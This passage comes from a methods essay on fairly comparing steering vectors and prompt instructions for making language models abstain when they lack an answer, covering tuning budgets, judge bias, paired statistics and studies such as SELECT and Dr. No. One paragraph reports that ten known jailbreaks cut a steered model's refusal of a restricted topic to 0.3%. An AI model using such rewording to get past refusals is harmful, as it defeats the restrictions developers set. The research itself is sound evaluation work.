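The format line raised abstention by about 70 points at every threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 didn't increase abstention, which fell by 5.5 points without the line and by 0.8 points with it. Abstention with the line was already too high to rise much, but that can't explain why it didn't rise without the line.

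The extra abstentions also included many questions the models could have answered correctly. When the prompt told the models never to abstain, they answered about 47% of the questions correctly. With the format line and a threshold of 0.75, they answered only 9% of the questions. Their accuracy on those rose to 84%, but they gave correct answers to only about 8% of the whole set. They therefore withheld roughly five of every six answers they could have got right.

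Individual decisions were often inconsistent too. A model that declines a question at one threshold should not answer it at a stricter one. Without the format line, models broke this rule on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one model did so on 40%.

To test whether the models couldn't estimate their own chances of being right, Moon showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means the threshold has no effect and 1 means the model applies it exactly, the 12 models averaged 0.037. This suggests that poor self-knowledge isn't the only problem, though the test is imperfect because some models' choices still depended partly on their own assessment of the answer. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But with the format line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5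 to 0.9 increased their abstention on ordinary questions by only about 3 points.

The I-CALM experiments also suggest that whether the prompt rewards abstaining matters much more than the size of the reward. GPT-5 mini answered 85% of questions when the prompt gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and didn't mention a reward for abstaining. A reward of 0.2 for abstaining lowered this to 69%, but a reward of 0.8 only lowered it to 65%, even though the confidence threshold for answering implied by the payoffs rose from 60% to 90%. Increasing the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100 made almost no difference to which questions the model declined to answer.

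More capable models may do better. Moon reports that in Kalai and colleagues' experiment, four frontier models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, abstained more as the threshold rose, although at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored worse than they would have by always abstaining. But steering needs access to a model's activations, so most steering experiments use small open models like the ones Moon tested. For those models, a scoring rule is mainly another way to increase abstention, and we can't assume that they apply the threshold it states.

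### Giving the instruction a dial

Steering has an adjustable strength, α, and an instruction needs a similar setting so that the two methods can be compared at the same over-abstention rate. The obvious candidate is the penalty c, which an experimenter can set to 1, 3 and 9, for example. But raising c may not change how often the model abstains, or may make it abstain less. When Moon raised the penalty for OLMo 3 from 1 to 3 to 4 points, the model answered 40%, 42% and 46% of questions.

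Graded wording is more promising. The experimenter writes a series of instructions, from "Reply 'I don't know' only if you have no idea" through "if you are more likely wrong than right" to "unless you are certain", and measures U and O for each. The measured rates, and not the apparent strictness of the words, then decide the order. Moon's wordings happen to cover a wide range. Averaged over the 12 models, with a 75% threshold wherever the wording included one, they gave these abstention rates:

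| Wording | Abstention |
|---|---|
| Rule plus a request for brevity | 9% |
| "Only answer if…", ending with "Otherwise, abstain" | 10% |
| Standard rule | 20% |
| Rule with a 3-point penalty | 24% |
| Rule naming "I don't know" and its points | 35% |
| Conditional rule with no threshold | 55% |
| Standard rule plus the format line | 91% |

These rates are over all questions, so they show how much abstention varies with the instruction's wording, but not whether one wording separates known from unknown answers better than another.

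Mixing two wordings at random fills the gap between their settings without further prompt writing. If one wording gives U = 60% and O = 10% and another gives U = 90% and O = 40%, using each for a random half of the questions gives U = 75% and O = 25%. Nobody would deploy such a mixture, but it shows what the instructions can achieve at that operating point.

Experimenters can control how often the model abstains more finely by having it state its confidence and applying a cut-off outside the model. Zong and colleagues did this with a simple prompt, setting the cut-off so that the model answered as many questions as it did with I-CALM. GPT-5 mini gave fewer wrong answers with the simple prompt than with I-CALM (32% against 36%), but Llama gave more (57% against 52%). The method works only if the stated confidences vary. In Moon's tests, OLMo 3 stated at least 90% confidence on 93% of questions,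 and Tulu 3 did so on 99%, so a cut-off below 90% would remove few answers. Because the method adds a filter to the instruction, experimenters should report it separately from the instruction alone.

To choose among candidates, the experimenter needs validation questions, separate from the test questions, that include both answerable and unanswerable ones. The procedure is short:

1. Write perhaps ten candidates that cover the ladder and several degrees of strictness, all with the same output format.
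2. Run each one on the validation questions and record U and O.
3. Drop any candidate that another one beats on both rates.
4. From the rest, pick the one with the highest U at the permitted level of O, or the best score on whatever measure the comparison will use.
5. Fix the wording before running the test.

The validation questions need to resemble the test questions. Moon used TriviaQA to choose between the standard rule, the rule with the format line, and abstaining on everything. At a threshold of 0.5, this led to the standard rule for 10 of the 12 models. On PopQA, which has harder questions, these choices scored on average 0.06 points per question below always abstaining, while the rule with the format line would have scored 0.01 above it.

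### Whether a tuned prompt is still "just asking"

Someone defending steering could object that this misses the point of the baseline, because instructions are attractive when they take only a minute to write. A prompt with eight solved examples, chosen from ten candidates on labelled data, takes work to build, and the model has to process the extra text with every question. If steering loses only to a prompt like that, it may still be the more convenient method.

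This is partly true, particularly for a developer who already has a working vector and a tight limit on prompt length. But steering takes time too, since it needs labelled examples and tuning. The same examples can go into the prompt or serve as validation questions, so tuning the instruction requires no new data. If the experimenter tunes only the vector, steering may do better only because it was tuned.

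The objection does show that there are two questions here, and experimenters should report an instruction baseline for each. The first is whether steering is worthwhile for a developer who would otherwise write a single sensible sentence. The baseline for that question is a plain instruction. It should be a rule for both cases, like the third step of the ladder, written before anyone sees results and not changed afterwards. The second question is whether the vector does anything that words can't, and its baseline is a tuned instruction. This should be the instruction that performs best on the validation questions, and it belongs in the instructed row of the four-cell design, with and without the vector.

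To claim that a steering vector adds something to asking, an experimenter needs to show a gain over the tuned instruction. If steering beats only the plain instruction, the result shows that it can save someone the work of writing a better prompt, which may be a useful convenience.

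## Matching settings, tuning effort and scoring

Even a good instruction can do worse than steering for reasons unrelated to the steering itself. The steered and instructed models may run with different settings, one method may get more tuning, or the scorer may misclassify one model's replies more often than the other's. Each of these differences can favour either method.

### Settings that must match

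The four cells should differ only in the instruction and the vector. Everything in this table should stay the same:

| Setting | What a mismatch can do |
|---|---|
| Model version | A later release may abstain more because of its training, and the method that runs on it gets the credit. |
| Chat template (the markers around the system prompt, the user's message and the reply) | The wrong template can make a model ignore its instruction. It can also change the prompt's last token, where many vectors come from. |
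| Rest of the system prompt | "Always give an answer" lowers abstention, and a format line that mentions "I don't know" can raise it. |
| Reasoning mode | Reasoning before the reply can make a model less likely to abstain. |
| Temperature and top-p | These control how often the model gives a reply other than its likeliest one. |
| Token limit | A low limit cuts off a reply that gives its reasons first and abstains at the end. |
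| Random seeds | With one run per method, luck can look like a difference. |
| Answer parser and judge | Two scorers can give identical replies different scores. |

Reasoning mode is easy to overlook because some chat templates switch it on or off. Kirichenko and colleagues found that two models trained to reason abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. When they gave one of the two a larger reasoning budget, its accuracy rose but its abstention stayed level or fell. If only the instructed model reasons, the comparison probably favours steering.

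Temperature sets how much randomness goes into choosing each token, and top-p restricts the choice to the most likely tokens. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model has a 40% chance of starting with "I don't know" and a 60% chance of starting its usual answer on each of 100 questions. It will abstain on about 40 of them at that temperature, but on none at a temperature of 0, where it always takes the most likely token. An experimenter who used a different temperature for each method could therefore find a 40-point gap caused only by the difference in temperature.

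Using the same seed doesn't make two runs match, since the replies diverge as soon as steering changes one token. Running several seeds per method and averaging the results for each question is better. Steering also depends on which examples were used to build the vector. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, a comparison of 23 steering, prompting and fine-tuning methods, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by training on five different samples of the data. They set the temperature to 0 for this test so that randomness in the replies wouldn't add to the variation.

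### Vectors and gates built under another prompt

Experimenters filling in the four cells will often use the same vector with both prompts, but it may not work equally well with both. The activation at the prompt's last token depends on all the text before it, including the system prompt, so an instruction to abstain shifts the activations for both kinds of question and may also change the difference between them. A vector built under the neutral prompt can then point in a slightly wrong direction, and it may be too strong for a model that is already closer to abstaining.

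Gates have a similar problem. Suppose a gate's abstention features average 1 on answerable questions and 3 on unanswerable ones under the neutral prompt. With its centre at 2, the gate might give g = 0.12 for the first average and g = 0.88 for the second. If the instruction raises both averages by 1.5, g rises to about 0.73 and 0.99. The averages are still 2 apart, but a typical answerable question now gets nearly three-quarters of the full push instead of about an eighth.

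This may have happened in Hasanov and colleagues' experiment. Their Qwen model answered 67.5% of answerable maths questions correctly with an abstention instruction, 69.2% with gated steering, and 50.7% with both. The instruction would produce a drop like this if it opened the gate. The drop would also occur if the instruction and the steering each moderately pushed the model towards abstaining, and together took many questions past its threshold. Recording g under both prompts would help distinguish these explanations.

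The remedy is to rebuild the vector, recalibrate the gate and choose α again with the instruction in the prompt. If an experimenter reuses the old vector and finds no gain over the instruction alone, the result shows only that this vector doesn't transfer to the new prompt.

### How tuning effort biases a comparison

Choosing settings on separate validation questions makes the test score an unbiased estimate of how well the chosen setting works. The comparison between methods can still be unfair, because a method with more candidate settings to choose from will usually end up with a better one.

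Suppose the true scores of the instructions someone might write are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of 20 instructions will on average score 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, or about 5.6 points, assuming validation finds it. The best of 5 would score about 3.5 points above the mean, and the best of 100 about 7.5. A steering method tuned over 20 settings could therefore beat a single instruction by several points even if the two methods were equally good.

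Validation doesn't always find the best candidate. With 200 questions and an accuracy near 70%, each validation score has a standard error of about 3.2 points. If these errors are independent, the chosen candidate is on average only 3.8 points better than a typical one, and its validation score overstates its true score by about 4.4 points. A fresh test set removes the overstatement but not the 3.8-point gain, which is a real improvement that the other method had no chance to make.

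*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tests a new steering method on AxBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can work a given concept into its replies. The paper reports that tuning the method separately for each concept added 0.14 to 0.19 points over one shared setting. That is about half of the method's lead of 0.28 to 0.32 points over the best rival steering method. Prompting still scored highest on this benchmark.

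Experimenters often tune only the steering. Hasanov and colleagues, for example, tuned several steering settings but used one abstention prompt. Yang and colleagues tried 14 strengths for most steering methods but only one prompt per concept, written by a language model. When they needed a single strength for each method, they chose it using the same questions they used for evaluation, which they admit may make the scores somewhat optimistic.

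Even so, no steering method in their tests expressed the target concept more strongly than prompting without causing more side effects on average. The extra strengths should have helped steering, so they can't explain why it didn't beat prompting. The choice of layer may have held steering back, however. All single-layer methods used layer 20, which is about 77% of the way through the smaller model and 48% through the larger one. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) found that the best region for steering depends heavily on the concept, so a fixed layer can make steering look unreliable when a strong intervention exists elsewhere. Layer choice can't be the whole explanation, since methods that steer at several layers didn't beat prompting on both measures either.

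### An equal-budget protocol

The simplest unit of tuning effort is one candidate scored once on the validation questions. A fair comparison gives each method the same number of these:

1. Divide the labelled questions into a building set, a validation set and a test set. The building set supplies the examples for the vector and any solved examples in the instructions.
2. Fix the number of candidates in advance. Twenty steering settings could be five layers with four strengths each, against 20 instructions.
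3. Score every candidate on the same validation questions, with the same measure and the same limit on over-abstention.
4. Tune the combination. Keep the best instruction and try 20 steering settings on top of it, including α = 0, so that the search can settle on no steering at all.
5. Give the instruction a second round too, by trying 20 rewrites of the best one. Otherwise the combination has had 40 candidates and the instruction alone only 20.
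6. Fix every choice, then run the test set once.

Testing the same number of candidates for each method doesn't guarantee each an equal chance of finding a good one, because 20 neighbouring steering strengths at one layer may behave almost identically, while 20 instructions may differ a great deal. Experimenters can check for this by reporting the best validation score each method reaches after 1, 5, 10 and 20 candidates, averaged over random orders. If one method is still improving at 20 and the other has levelled off, a larger budget could change the result.

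### What the scorer counts as an abstention

A scorer needs at least three categories: answers, abstentions and garbled text. Some experimenters use phrase matching, which searches each reply for strings such as "I don't know". Others use a judge, a second language model that reads and classifies each reply.

Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, show how much the choice of scoring method can matter. They steered four open models on impossible maths and code questions and on questions about a passage, and scored the replies with a list of phrases. When they rescored the same replies under a stricter rubric, with a language model's help, 17 of the 24 steering effects shrank. Where the vector pushed towards abstaining, this was usually because the phrase list had counted a reply as an abstention when it gave a definite answer, such as "The result is 20", and then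 added an irrelevant warning about errors.

Garbled text caused another large error. Mistral 7B's abstention rate on answerable passage questions at first seemed 34 percentage points higher with the vector than with a random direction, but the difference fell to 4 points after rescoring. At that steering strength, 66% of the steered outputs were garbled, and the phrase list could count garbled text as an abstention if it contained a refusal word. An earlier check of the phrase list, made before the rubric changed, had found only 4 disagreements in 4,500 replies, but high agreement gives little assurance that the scores are right if the definition of abstention is too loose.

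The safest approach is to count garbled text as a failure on both answerable and unanswerable questions, and to report its rate separately. Suppose a steered model abstains on 50 of 100 unanswerable questions, answers 20 and produces garbled text on 30. A scorer that treats every reply without an answer as an abstention would report U = 80%, when the true figure is 50%. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule, counting a harmful reply only if it is also coherent. As steering strength increased, the paper's measure rose at first and then fell as the text broke down.

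Phrase matching can also favour the instruction. An instructed model tends to use the exact words it was given, so the scorer finds nearly all of its abstentions. A steered model may write "No novel by that title exists", which a short list of phrases would miss.

A judge can recognise such replies, but it may also count hedges as abstentions. In a check in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), an automatic detector labelled 43 of 100 replies as abstentions, while human annotators labelled only 33 by majority vote. Hedging language caused most of the false positives. Some of those replies discussed missing information at length but still ended with a definite answer.

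If a judge makes this mistake equally often for both methods, it mostly makes the difference between them look smaller. If it makes the mistake more often for one method, it can create a difference that isn't there. Suppose two models each abstain on 30% of questions, and the judge recognises 90% of those abstentions. The first model's other answers are plain, and the judge wrongly counts 5% of them as abstentions. The second model's are hedged, and it wrongly counts 20% of them. The measured abstention rates are then 30.5% and 41%, even though the models abstain equally often.

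Judges with similar accuracy can also make different kinds of mistakes. Kirichenko and colleagues tested three judges, all 88% or 89% accurate. Llama 3.1 8B found 83% of the abstentions, and 86% of the replies it flagged were abstentions. GPT-4o found 77% of the abstentions, and 96% of the replies it flagged were abstentions. Changing the judge could therefore change U by several points.

Better rubrics improve scoring. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of when AI agents should decline to act, reports that its judge at first missed partial abstention, where the agent blocks the problematic step but completes the safe ones. With the revised rubric, the judge disagreed with the human majority on only 4 of 200 replies, though all four were false positives.

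The judge should be given the question and the reply, but not the method, the system prompt or whether abstaining was correct. Kirichenko and colleagues do give their judge the label for whether abstaining was correct, with a warning that the label may be wrong. Including the label could raise the score of a method that hedges a lot, because the judge may classify the same vague reply as an abstention when the question is unanswerable and as an answer when it is answerable.

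Blinding is never complete, since the wording of a reply can reveal the instruction behind it. People should check a random sample of perhaps 100 replies from each method, without being told which method produced them. The experimenter can then report the judge's false positives and false negatives for each method, because a single accuracy figure for all replies would hide a bias towards one style.

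### Paired tests

Both methods are tested on the same questions, so the analysis should compare them question by question. Suppose that, out of 400 questions, only steering is right on 40 and only the instruction is right on 28. On the other 332, both are right or both are wrong. Steering leads by 12 questions, or 3 percentage points.

McNemar's test uses only the 68 questions on which the methods differ. If neither method were better, each would be equally likely to win any one of these. With b = 40 and c = 28, the test statistic is

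(b − c)²/(b + c) = 144/68 ≈ 2.12

which gives p ≈ 0.15. (The exact version of the test gives about 0.18.) A lead this large would be fairly common if the methods were equally good.

The 95% confidence interval for steering's lead runs from about −1 to +7 points. The standard error is about 2.1 points, but it would be 3.3 if we ignored the pairing and treated the results as coming from two separate sets of questions, with accuracies near 70%. Even with pairing, we would need about 1,500 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point difference, if the methods still disagreed on 17% of them.

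McNemar's test works for accuracy, or for U and O separately, but not for the harmonic mean or d′, which aren't averages over questions. For these the experimenter can use a paired bootstrap. The experimenter draws questions at random with replacement, separately for answerable and unanswerable ones, keeping all the methods' replies to each question together, and then recalculates the difference between the methods. After several thousand repetitions of both steps, the middle 95% of the differences gives the confidence interval. If the test contains matched pairs of solvable and unsolvable questions, each pair should stay together, and so should replies to the same question from different seeds.

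Yang and colleagues use a paired bootstrap with 5,000 resamples of concepts instead of questions. They point out that their intervals account for the choice of concepts, but not for the training seed or any further randomness in the replies and judging.

### Testing for equivalence

A p-value of 0.15 doesn't show that the instruction matches steering. The interval in the example still allows steering to be 7 points better, and a smaller test would have been even less likely to find a difference. To claim the two methods are equivalent, the experimenter has to rule out any difference large enough to matter.

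This requires choosing a margin before seeing the results. Suppose the margin is 3 points because a developer wouldn't use steering for a smaller gain. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, one to reject the possibility that steering is at least 3 points better and one to reject the possibility that it is at least 3 points worse. At the 5% level, both tests reject if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −3 and +3.

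In the example, the 90% interval runs from about −0.4 to +6.4 points, so the experiment shows neither a difference nor equivalence. Suppose instead that a test has 2,000 questions, and only steering is right on 176 of them while only the instruction is right on 164. Steering then leads by 0.6 points, with an interval from about −0.9 to +2.1, which is good evidence that the methods are equivalent within 3 points.

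A developer who only wants to know whether the instruction is good enough can use just one of the two tests. The instruction passes if the interval rules out a lead of 3 points or more for steering, even if the instruction might be much better.

### A checklist for reading a comparison

- Did the experimenters run the instructed model with the same version, template, reasoning mode, decoding settings and token limit as the steered one?
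- Apart from the instruction, were the prompts the same, with "I don't know" an acceptable reply in every condition?
- Did they build or retune the vector and any gate under the prompt used in the test?
- How many candidates did each method get, and did the experimenters choose among them without using the test questions?
- Do they report over-abstention and garbled text, and keep hedges separate from abstentions?
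- Was the judge blind, and did people check it on replies from each method?
- Is there a paired test or a confidence interval for the difference?
- If they claim that the methods perform equally well, did they set a margin in advance and test for equivalence?

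## Testing on prompts that neither method was tuned on

A separate test set gives an unbiased score for questions like the ones used in tuning, but users will ask other kinds too. A vector built from questions about invented novels may encode missing knowledge, novels in general, or the slightly odd titles that a language model makes up. Any of these could raise abstention on questions about other invented novels, but only missing knowledge is likely to help when someone asks about a passage that leaves out the answer.

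### Degrees of "held out"

Test questions can differ from the tuning questions in at least four ways. In this table, the steering vector and the instruction's examples both come from questions of the form "Who wrote the novel X?", with free-text replies.

| What is new | Example of a test question | What success would show |
|---|---|---|
| The items | The same sentence with a different invented title | The method doesn't depend on particular titles |
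| The subject | "What is the capital of Pineworth?" (an invented country) | It works on invented things other than novels |
| The reason for being unanswerable | "Who wrote this novel?", about a passage that doesn't name the author | It responds to missing evidence as well as to unknown names |
| The answer format | An invented title with four lettered options, one of them "unanswerable" | It affects the decision to abstain, and not just the choice of certain words |

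New items are the easiest test, but a necessary one, because a vector averaged from a few dozen examples might reflect quirks of those examples. A new answer format is a harder test. Lavi and colleagues chose their vectors for raising the probability of the first token of "unanswerable", and such a vector may do little when the model has to abstain by choosing the letter D. Experimenters should change the instruction only by updating the reply it names to fit the new format.

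It is best for test prompts to differ from the tuning prompts in only one way at a time. Hasanov and colleagues steered with features found on synthetic maths problems, and the benefit carried over to other maths sets but not to questions that require combining several facts. In those questions, both the subject and the reason for abstaining were new, so we can't tell which change made the benefit disappear.

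### The same split for examples and vectors

Solved examples in a prompt are tuning data, just like the examples used to compute a steering vector. If the prompt includes a question about an invented country and the vector was computed only from examples about novels, a test on other invented countries covers a subject that is new only to steering. The instruction might then do better only because its test was easier.

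To prevent this, experimenters should split the data by subject before splitting it by question. For example, questions about novels, films and rivers could go into the building and validation sets, and questions about companies and football clubs into the test set. Experimenters would then use only the first group to build the vector and the gate, pick the solved examples and choose every setting. Both versions of a matched pair need to stay on the same side of the split, and each invented name should appear on only one side.

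The wording of an instruction can also leak information about the test set. "If you do not know the answer, say so" applies to any subject, and this generality is a legitimate advantage of instructions. But if an experimenter reads the test questions and then adds "or if the passage does not contain the answer", that is equivalent to building the steering vector from test examples. The simplest safeguard is to write all the instructions before choosing the test sets.

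The right steering strength can change with the questions, so it helps to report two results. The first keeps α unchanged, as it would be when a developer's model meets unexpected questions. The second uses an α chosen again on a few validation questions of the new kind, to show whether the vector is still useful at a suitable strength. The instruction should get the same extra tuning.

A large test can still be weak evidence about new subjects if it covers only a few of them. Results on questions about the same subject tend to be similar. With n questions in total, m per subject, and a correlation of ρ between results within a subject, the test is worth about

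n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent questions. Ten subjects with 100 questions each and a correlation of 0.1 are worth about 92 questions, not 1,000. The bootstrap should therefore resample whole subjects.

### SELECT: declining one concept

Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2025), in *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*, compared instructions and steering on a benchmark designed to test how far abstention spreads. The benchmark, SELECT, contains 394 harmless concepts from YAGO, a database that records which things are kinds of other things. The experimenters make a model decline questions about one concept, such as rivers, and then measure three rates:

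- **Abstention rate:** how often it declines questions about rivers.
- **Generalisation:** how often it declines questions about sub-concepts, such as the Nile.
- **Specificity:** how often it answers questions about siblings and ancestors, such as oceans and bodies of water.

Here the model is declining a topic, which is different from judging its own knowledge. It may know a great deal about rivers but abstain because the developer has ruled them out. A good score shows that a method can apply a restriction the developer set, but not that it can find the limits of what the model knows. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are best read as historical results.

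Vasisht and colleagues tested two kinds of prompt. The plain one told the model to reply "Abstained" to any question about the concept. The other added six solved examples with reasoning: one about the concept itself, two about sub-concepts, and three about sibling and parent concepts.

Their steering was conditional. A gate compared the model's activation with a vector for the concept, and if the two were similar enough, the method added a refusal vector built from harmful and harmless requests. These are the abstention rates on the concept itself, in per cent:

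| Model | Plain prompt | Prompt with examples | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 25.2 | 99.4 | 81.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.1 | 96.3 | 79.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.4 | 97.0 | 97.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 97.4 | 76.1 | 89.7 |

On every model, the better of the two prompts matched or beat steering, but which prompt was better depended on the model. Adding examples made the instruction work on Gemma 2 2B, where it had done poorly without them, but made it less effective on Mistral.

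The other two rates show a different pattern. In the last column, U is generalisation and O is the share of sibling and ancestor questions declined. The column's values are rough because they are based on averages over many concepts.

| Model | Method | Generalisation | Specificity | Average | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Plain prompt | 6.0% | 97.9% | 52.0% | 0.48 |
| | With examples | 97.6% | 23.3% | 60.5% | 1.25 |
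| | Steering | 53.2% | 90.8% | 72.0% | 1.41 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Plain prompt | 50.2% | 91.6% | 70.9% | 1.38 |
| | With examples | 64.9% | 81.3% | 73.1% | 1.27 |
| | Steering | 63.3% | 84.2% | 73.8% | 1.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Plain prompt | 72.6% | 78.5% | 75.6% | 1.39 |
| | With examples | 83.8% | 68.6% | 76.2% | 1.47 |
| | Steering | 69.0% | 79.2% | 74.1% | 1.31 |
| Mistral 7B | Plain prompt | 87.6% | 49.2% | 68.4% | 1.14 |
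| | With examples | 41.3% | 94.9% | 68.1% | 1.42 |
| | Steering | 57.4% | 91.3% | 74.4% | 1.55 |

On Llama and Gemma 2 9B, the three methods' averages are within 3 points of each other. Steering leads by nearly 12 points on Gemma 2 2B and by about 6 on Mistral.

On those two models, though, the prompts were at opposite extremes. Gemma 2 2B declined almost no sub-concept questions with the plain prompt, but with examples it declined 77% of the questions about siblings and ancestors. The d′ column suggests that much of steering's lead comes from a better operating point. With the same d′ but steering's specificity, the prompt with examples would have declined about 47% of sub-concept questions on Gemma 2 2B (53% for steering) and about 52% on Mistral (57% for steering).

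Nobody tested such a prompt, so this depends on the usual equal-spread assumption. Choosing at random between the two tested prompts would reach only 15% on Gemma 2 2B and 45% on Mistral at the same specificity. Steering clearly beat the prompts it was compared with on these models, but a prompt of intermediate strictness might have performed nearly as well.

The prompts' wording may also have limited their performance. According to the appendix, Vasisht and colleagues told the model to answer normally only when a question was unrelated to the concept. A question about bodies of water in general is related to rivers, so a model that declined it was arguably following the instruction, but declining lowered its specificity. An instruction covering both cases could have been "Decline questions about rivers, including individual rivers. Answer questions about lakes, oceans or bodies of water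 in general."

Each kind of prompt had one fixed wording, but the experimenters adjusted the steering layers and strength by trial and error until the model declined more than 90% of 40 harmless questions.

The test was also less held out than the word "generalisation" suggests. Its questions were new for the gate and both prompts, but the gate and the prompt with examples already used the same kinds of boundary case, and the gate used more of them. The gate's 20 related questions included five about sub-concepts, and its 20 unrelated ones included five about parents and siblings. Only the plain prompt left the model to infer the boundary from the concept's name.

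Abstention still fell with distance from the target concept. On Llama, under both prompting and steering, it was 20 to 60 points lower for sub-concepts five steps below the target than for those one step below. Vasisht and colleagues found that gaps in the models' knowledge of which sub-concepts belong to the target could explain at most about 35% of the failures.

SELECT also has 156 combined concepts, such as dumping plastics in rivers. Steering again had the best average on Gemma 2 2B and Mistral, but its d′ was only slightly higher than the better prompt's (0.80 against 0.75, and 1.06 against 1.04). It tied with the plain prompt on Llama, and on Gemma 2 9B it averaged almost 3 points less than the prompt with examples. These results weaken the case that steering is generally better at deciding when to abstain.

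In a small test, the experimenters rewrote questions about 30 concepts using ten known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round refusals. In the worst case, Llama still declined 67% of questions about the target concept with the example-based prompt and 23% with the plain prompt, but only 0.3% with steering. All three rates had been near 97% on ordinarily worded questions. Few users phrase questions like this, but the result shows that methods that perform equally well on familiar wording can perform very differently when the wording changes. Steering may have failed because the gate stayed closed or because the jailbreaks overcame the refusal vector.

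### Vectors for three reasons to abstain

Itai and colleagues address missing knowledge more directly. They built separate directions for ambiguous questions, questions about things that don't exist, and harmful requests. They used 64 matched pairs to build each direction and tested on another 128 pairs for each reason to abstain. They paired each ambiguous question with a clear version that added a detail, such as the year of a film.

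The main experiments steered Qwen3-4B at every layer. In some of the middle layers, adding a direction raised U for ambiguous questions and for questions about invented things. U couldn't rise for harmful requests because the model already refused all of them. O also rose for all three reasons for abstaining. As in Lavi and colleagues' experiment, the aim was to show an effect, so the main results use the steering strength that changed abstention most while rarely breaking the text.

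They also built directions from unmatched sources, for example by taking harmful requests from one dataset and harmless requests from another. These directions had consistently smaller effects than the matched ones, probably because they also captured unrelated differences between the datasets.

However, the test pairs were built in the same way as the pairs behind the matched directions, which gave those directions an advantage. Running both on questions from a third source would show how much of the difference remains. Itai and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested any direction on data built differently.

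Even the 128 pairs may not be fully held out. The experimenters compared steering strengths at the layer with the largest effect, and they don't describe a separate validation set for choosing that layer. The strength curves may therefore overstate the effect somewhat. This is unlikely to explain the whole effect, since the effect appears across several middle layers.

The most informative test of transfer applied the direction for one reason to abstain to questions that involved another reason. Subtracting the ambiguity direction made the model abstain less on questions about invented things but barely affected its refusal of harmful requests. The missing-knowledge and harm directions each affected abstention for both of the other reasons. In one example, the unsteered model said it didn't recall a character in a film, but with the harm direction subtracted, it invented an actress who had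 played her.

The directions overlap only slightly. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.19 between missing knowledge and harm, 0.16 between ambiguity and missing knowledge, and 0.09 between ambiguity and harm. At 0.19, a push of 16 units along the harm direction is also a push of about 3 units along the missing-knowledge direction. This may be enough to matter, because the matched directions had noticeable effects even at small strengths.

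Itai and colleagues compare their matched directions with the unsteered model, unmatched directions and random vectors, but they include no instruction baseline. So we don't know whether a sentence such as "If the question is ambiguous or refers to something that does not exist, say so" would have raised U as much on the same pairs while raising O less. Nor do we know whether combining the directions with that instruction would work better than the instruction alone.

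The transfer between reasons for abstaining has no instruction baseline either. An experimenter could write three instructions, each naming one reason, and run each on all three test sets. If an instruction about ambiguous questions also made the model abstain more on invented things, some of the transfer would have little to do with steering and might come from a general tendency to abstain that either method can increase. A fourth instruction covering all three reasons would show how much a developer could gain just by broadening the instruction.

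### Transfer with and without an instruction

*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tests steering with and without an instruction, on a different dataset from the one that supplied the vector. The models answer questions about videos of simulated physical scenes. Each answerable video has an unanswerable partner, in which a wall hides the outcome or a chaotic scene, such as tumbling dice, stops before the result is settled. Two other datasets keep the video intact and ask a question that can't be answered from it.

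The instruction told the models to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient. The steering test used 50 pairs for each of eight combinations of source and target dataset. The experimenters pushed the model towards abstaining on answerable videos and away from abstaining on unanswerable ones. For Qwen3-VL-8B, with vectors built under a neutral prompt, the averages were:

| Prompt during the test | O without steering | O, pushed towards abstaining | U without steering | U, pushed away from abstaining |
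|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0% | 1% | 10% | 4% |
| Instruction | 11% | 54% | 67% | 32% |

The instruction alone raised U by 57 points and O by 11. The vector could hardly make the model abstain on answerable videos under the neutral prompt, but it had a large effect when the instruction was present. Testing with only a neutral prompt would therefore have been misleading about how well the vector transfers.

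This pattern depends on the model. On LLaVA-Video-7B, the same kind of push raised O to 50% under both prompts. On Gemma 4 E4B, it raised O from 3% to 17% under the neutral prompt and from 25% to 39% under the instruction.

The effect also depended on which dataset the vector came from. When Qwen was given the instruction, adding vectors from the datasets about hidden outcomes and unobservable details raised O from 11% to 75% on other kinds of scene, while vectors from the chaotic datasets raised it only to 15%. Yet a vector from the chaotic videos produced 70% abstention on answerable chaotic videos, so testing it only on that kind of scene would not have shown that it might fail on others.

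Every abstention on an answerable video is a mistake, so these results show that the push transfers, not that the model's judgement improves. The main results leave out the condition a developer would care about most, which combines the instruction with a push towards abstaining on unanswerable videos. We can still calculate an upper limit on U − O in that condition for Qwen at this strength. With the instruction alone, U − O is 56 points. Adding the push raises O to 54%, so U − O could be at most 46 points, even if the model abstained on every unanswerable video. A weaker push might do better.

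## A direct comparison on unanswerable questions

The main TRAPSBench results don't include a run on unanswerable questions that combines an abstention instruction with steering towards abstention. Hasanov and colleagues include this combination in *Dr. No*, where they test two models with neither method, with an abstention prompt, with steering, and with both. Adding steering to the prompt raised the score in three of the five comparisons below and lowered it in two. These results depend heavily on the prompt, because the researchers used a single wording that suited some tests far better than others.

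### How Dr. No builds and applies its vector

The method, also called Dr. No, combines SAE features with a gate. It picks the features from a mining corpus, which is a large set of labelled questions. For images, Hasanov and colleagues took 5,000 answerable questions from GQA, a collection of questions about photographs, and altered each one in four ways to get 20,000 unanswerable questions. The alterations shifted the question's meaning, asked about an object that wasn't in the picture, added a false premise, or removed the right answer from the options. The rest of the procedure has four steps:

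1. Run the model on the corpus, keep the questions it handles correctly, and record how active each SAE feature is at the prompt's last token.
2. For each feature, subtract its average activity on answerable questions from its average on unanswerable ones. The three largest positive differences give the abstention features. The three largest negative ones give the "commitment" features, which are more active when the model answers.
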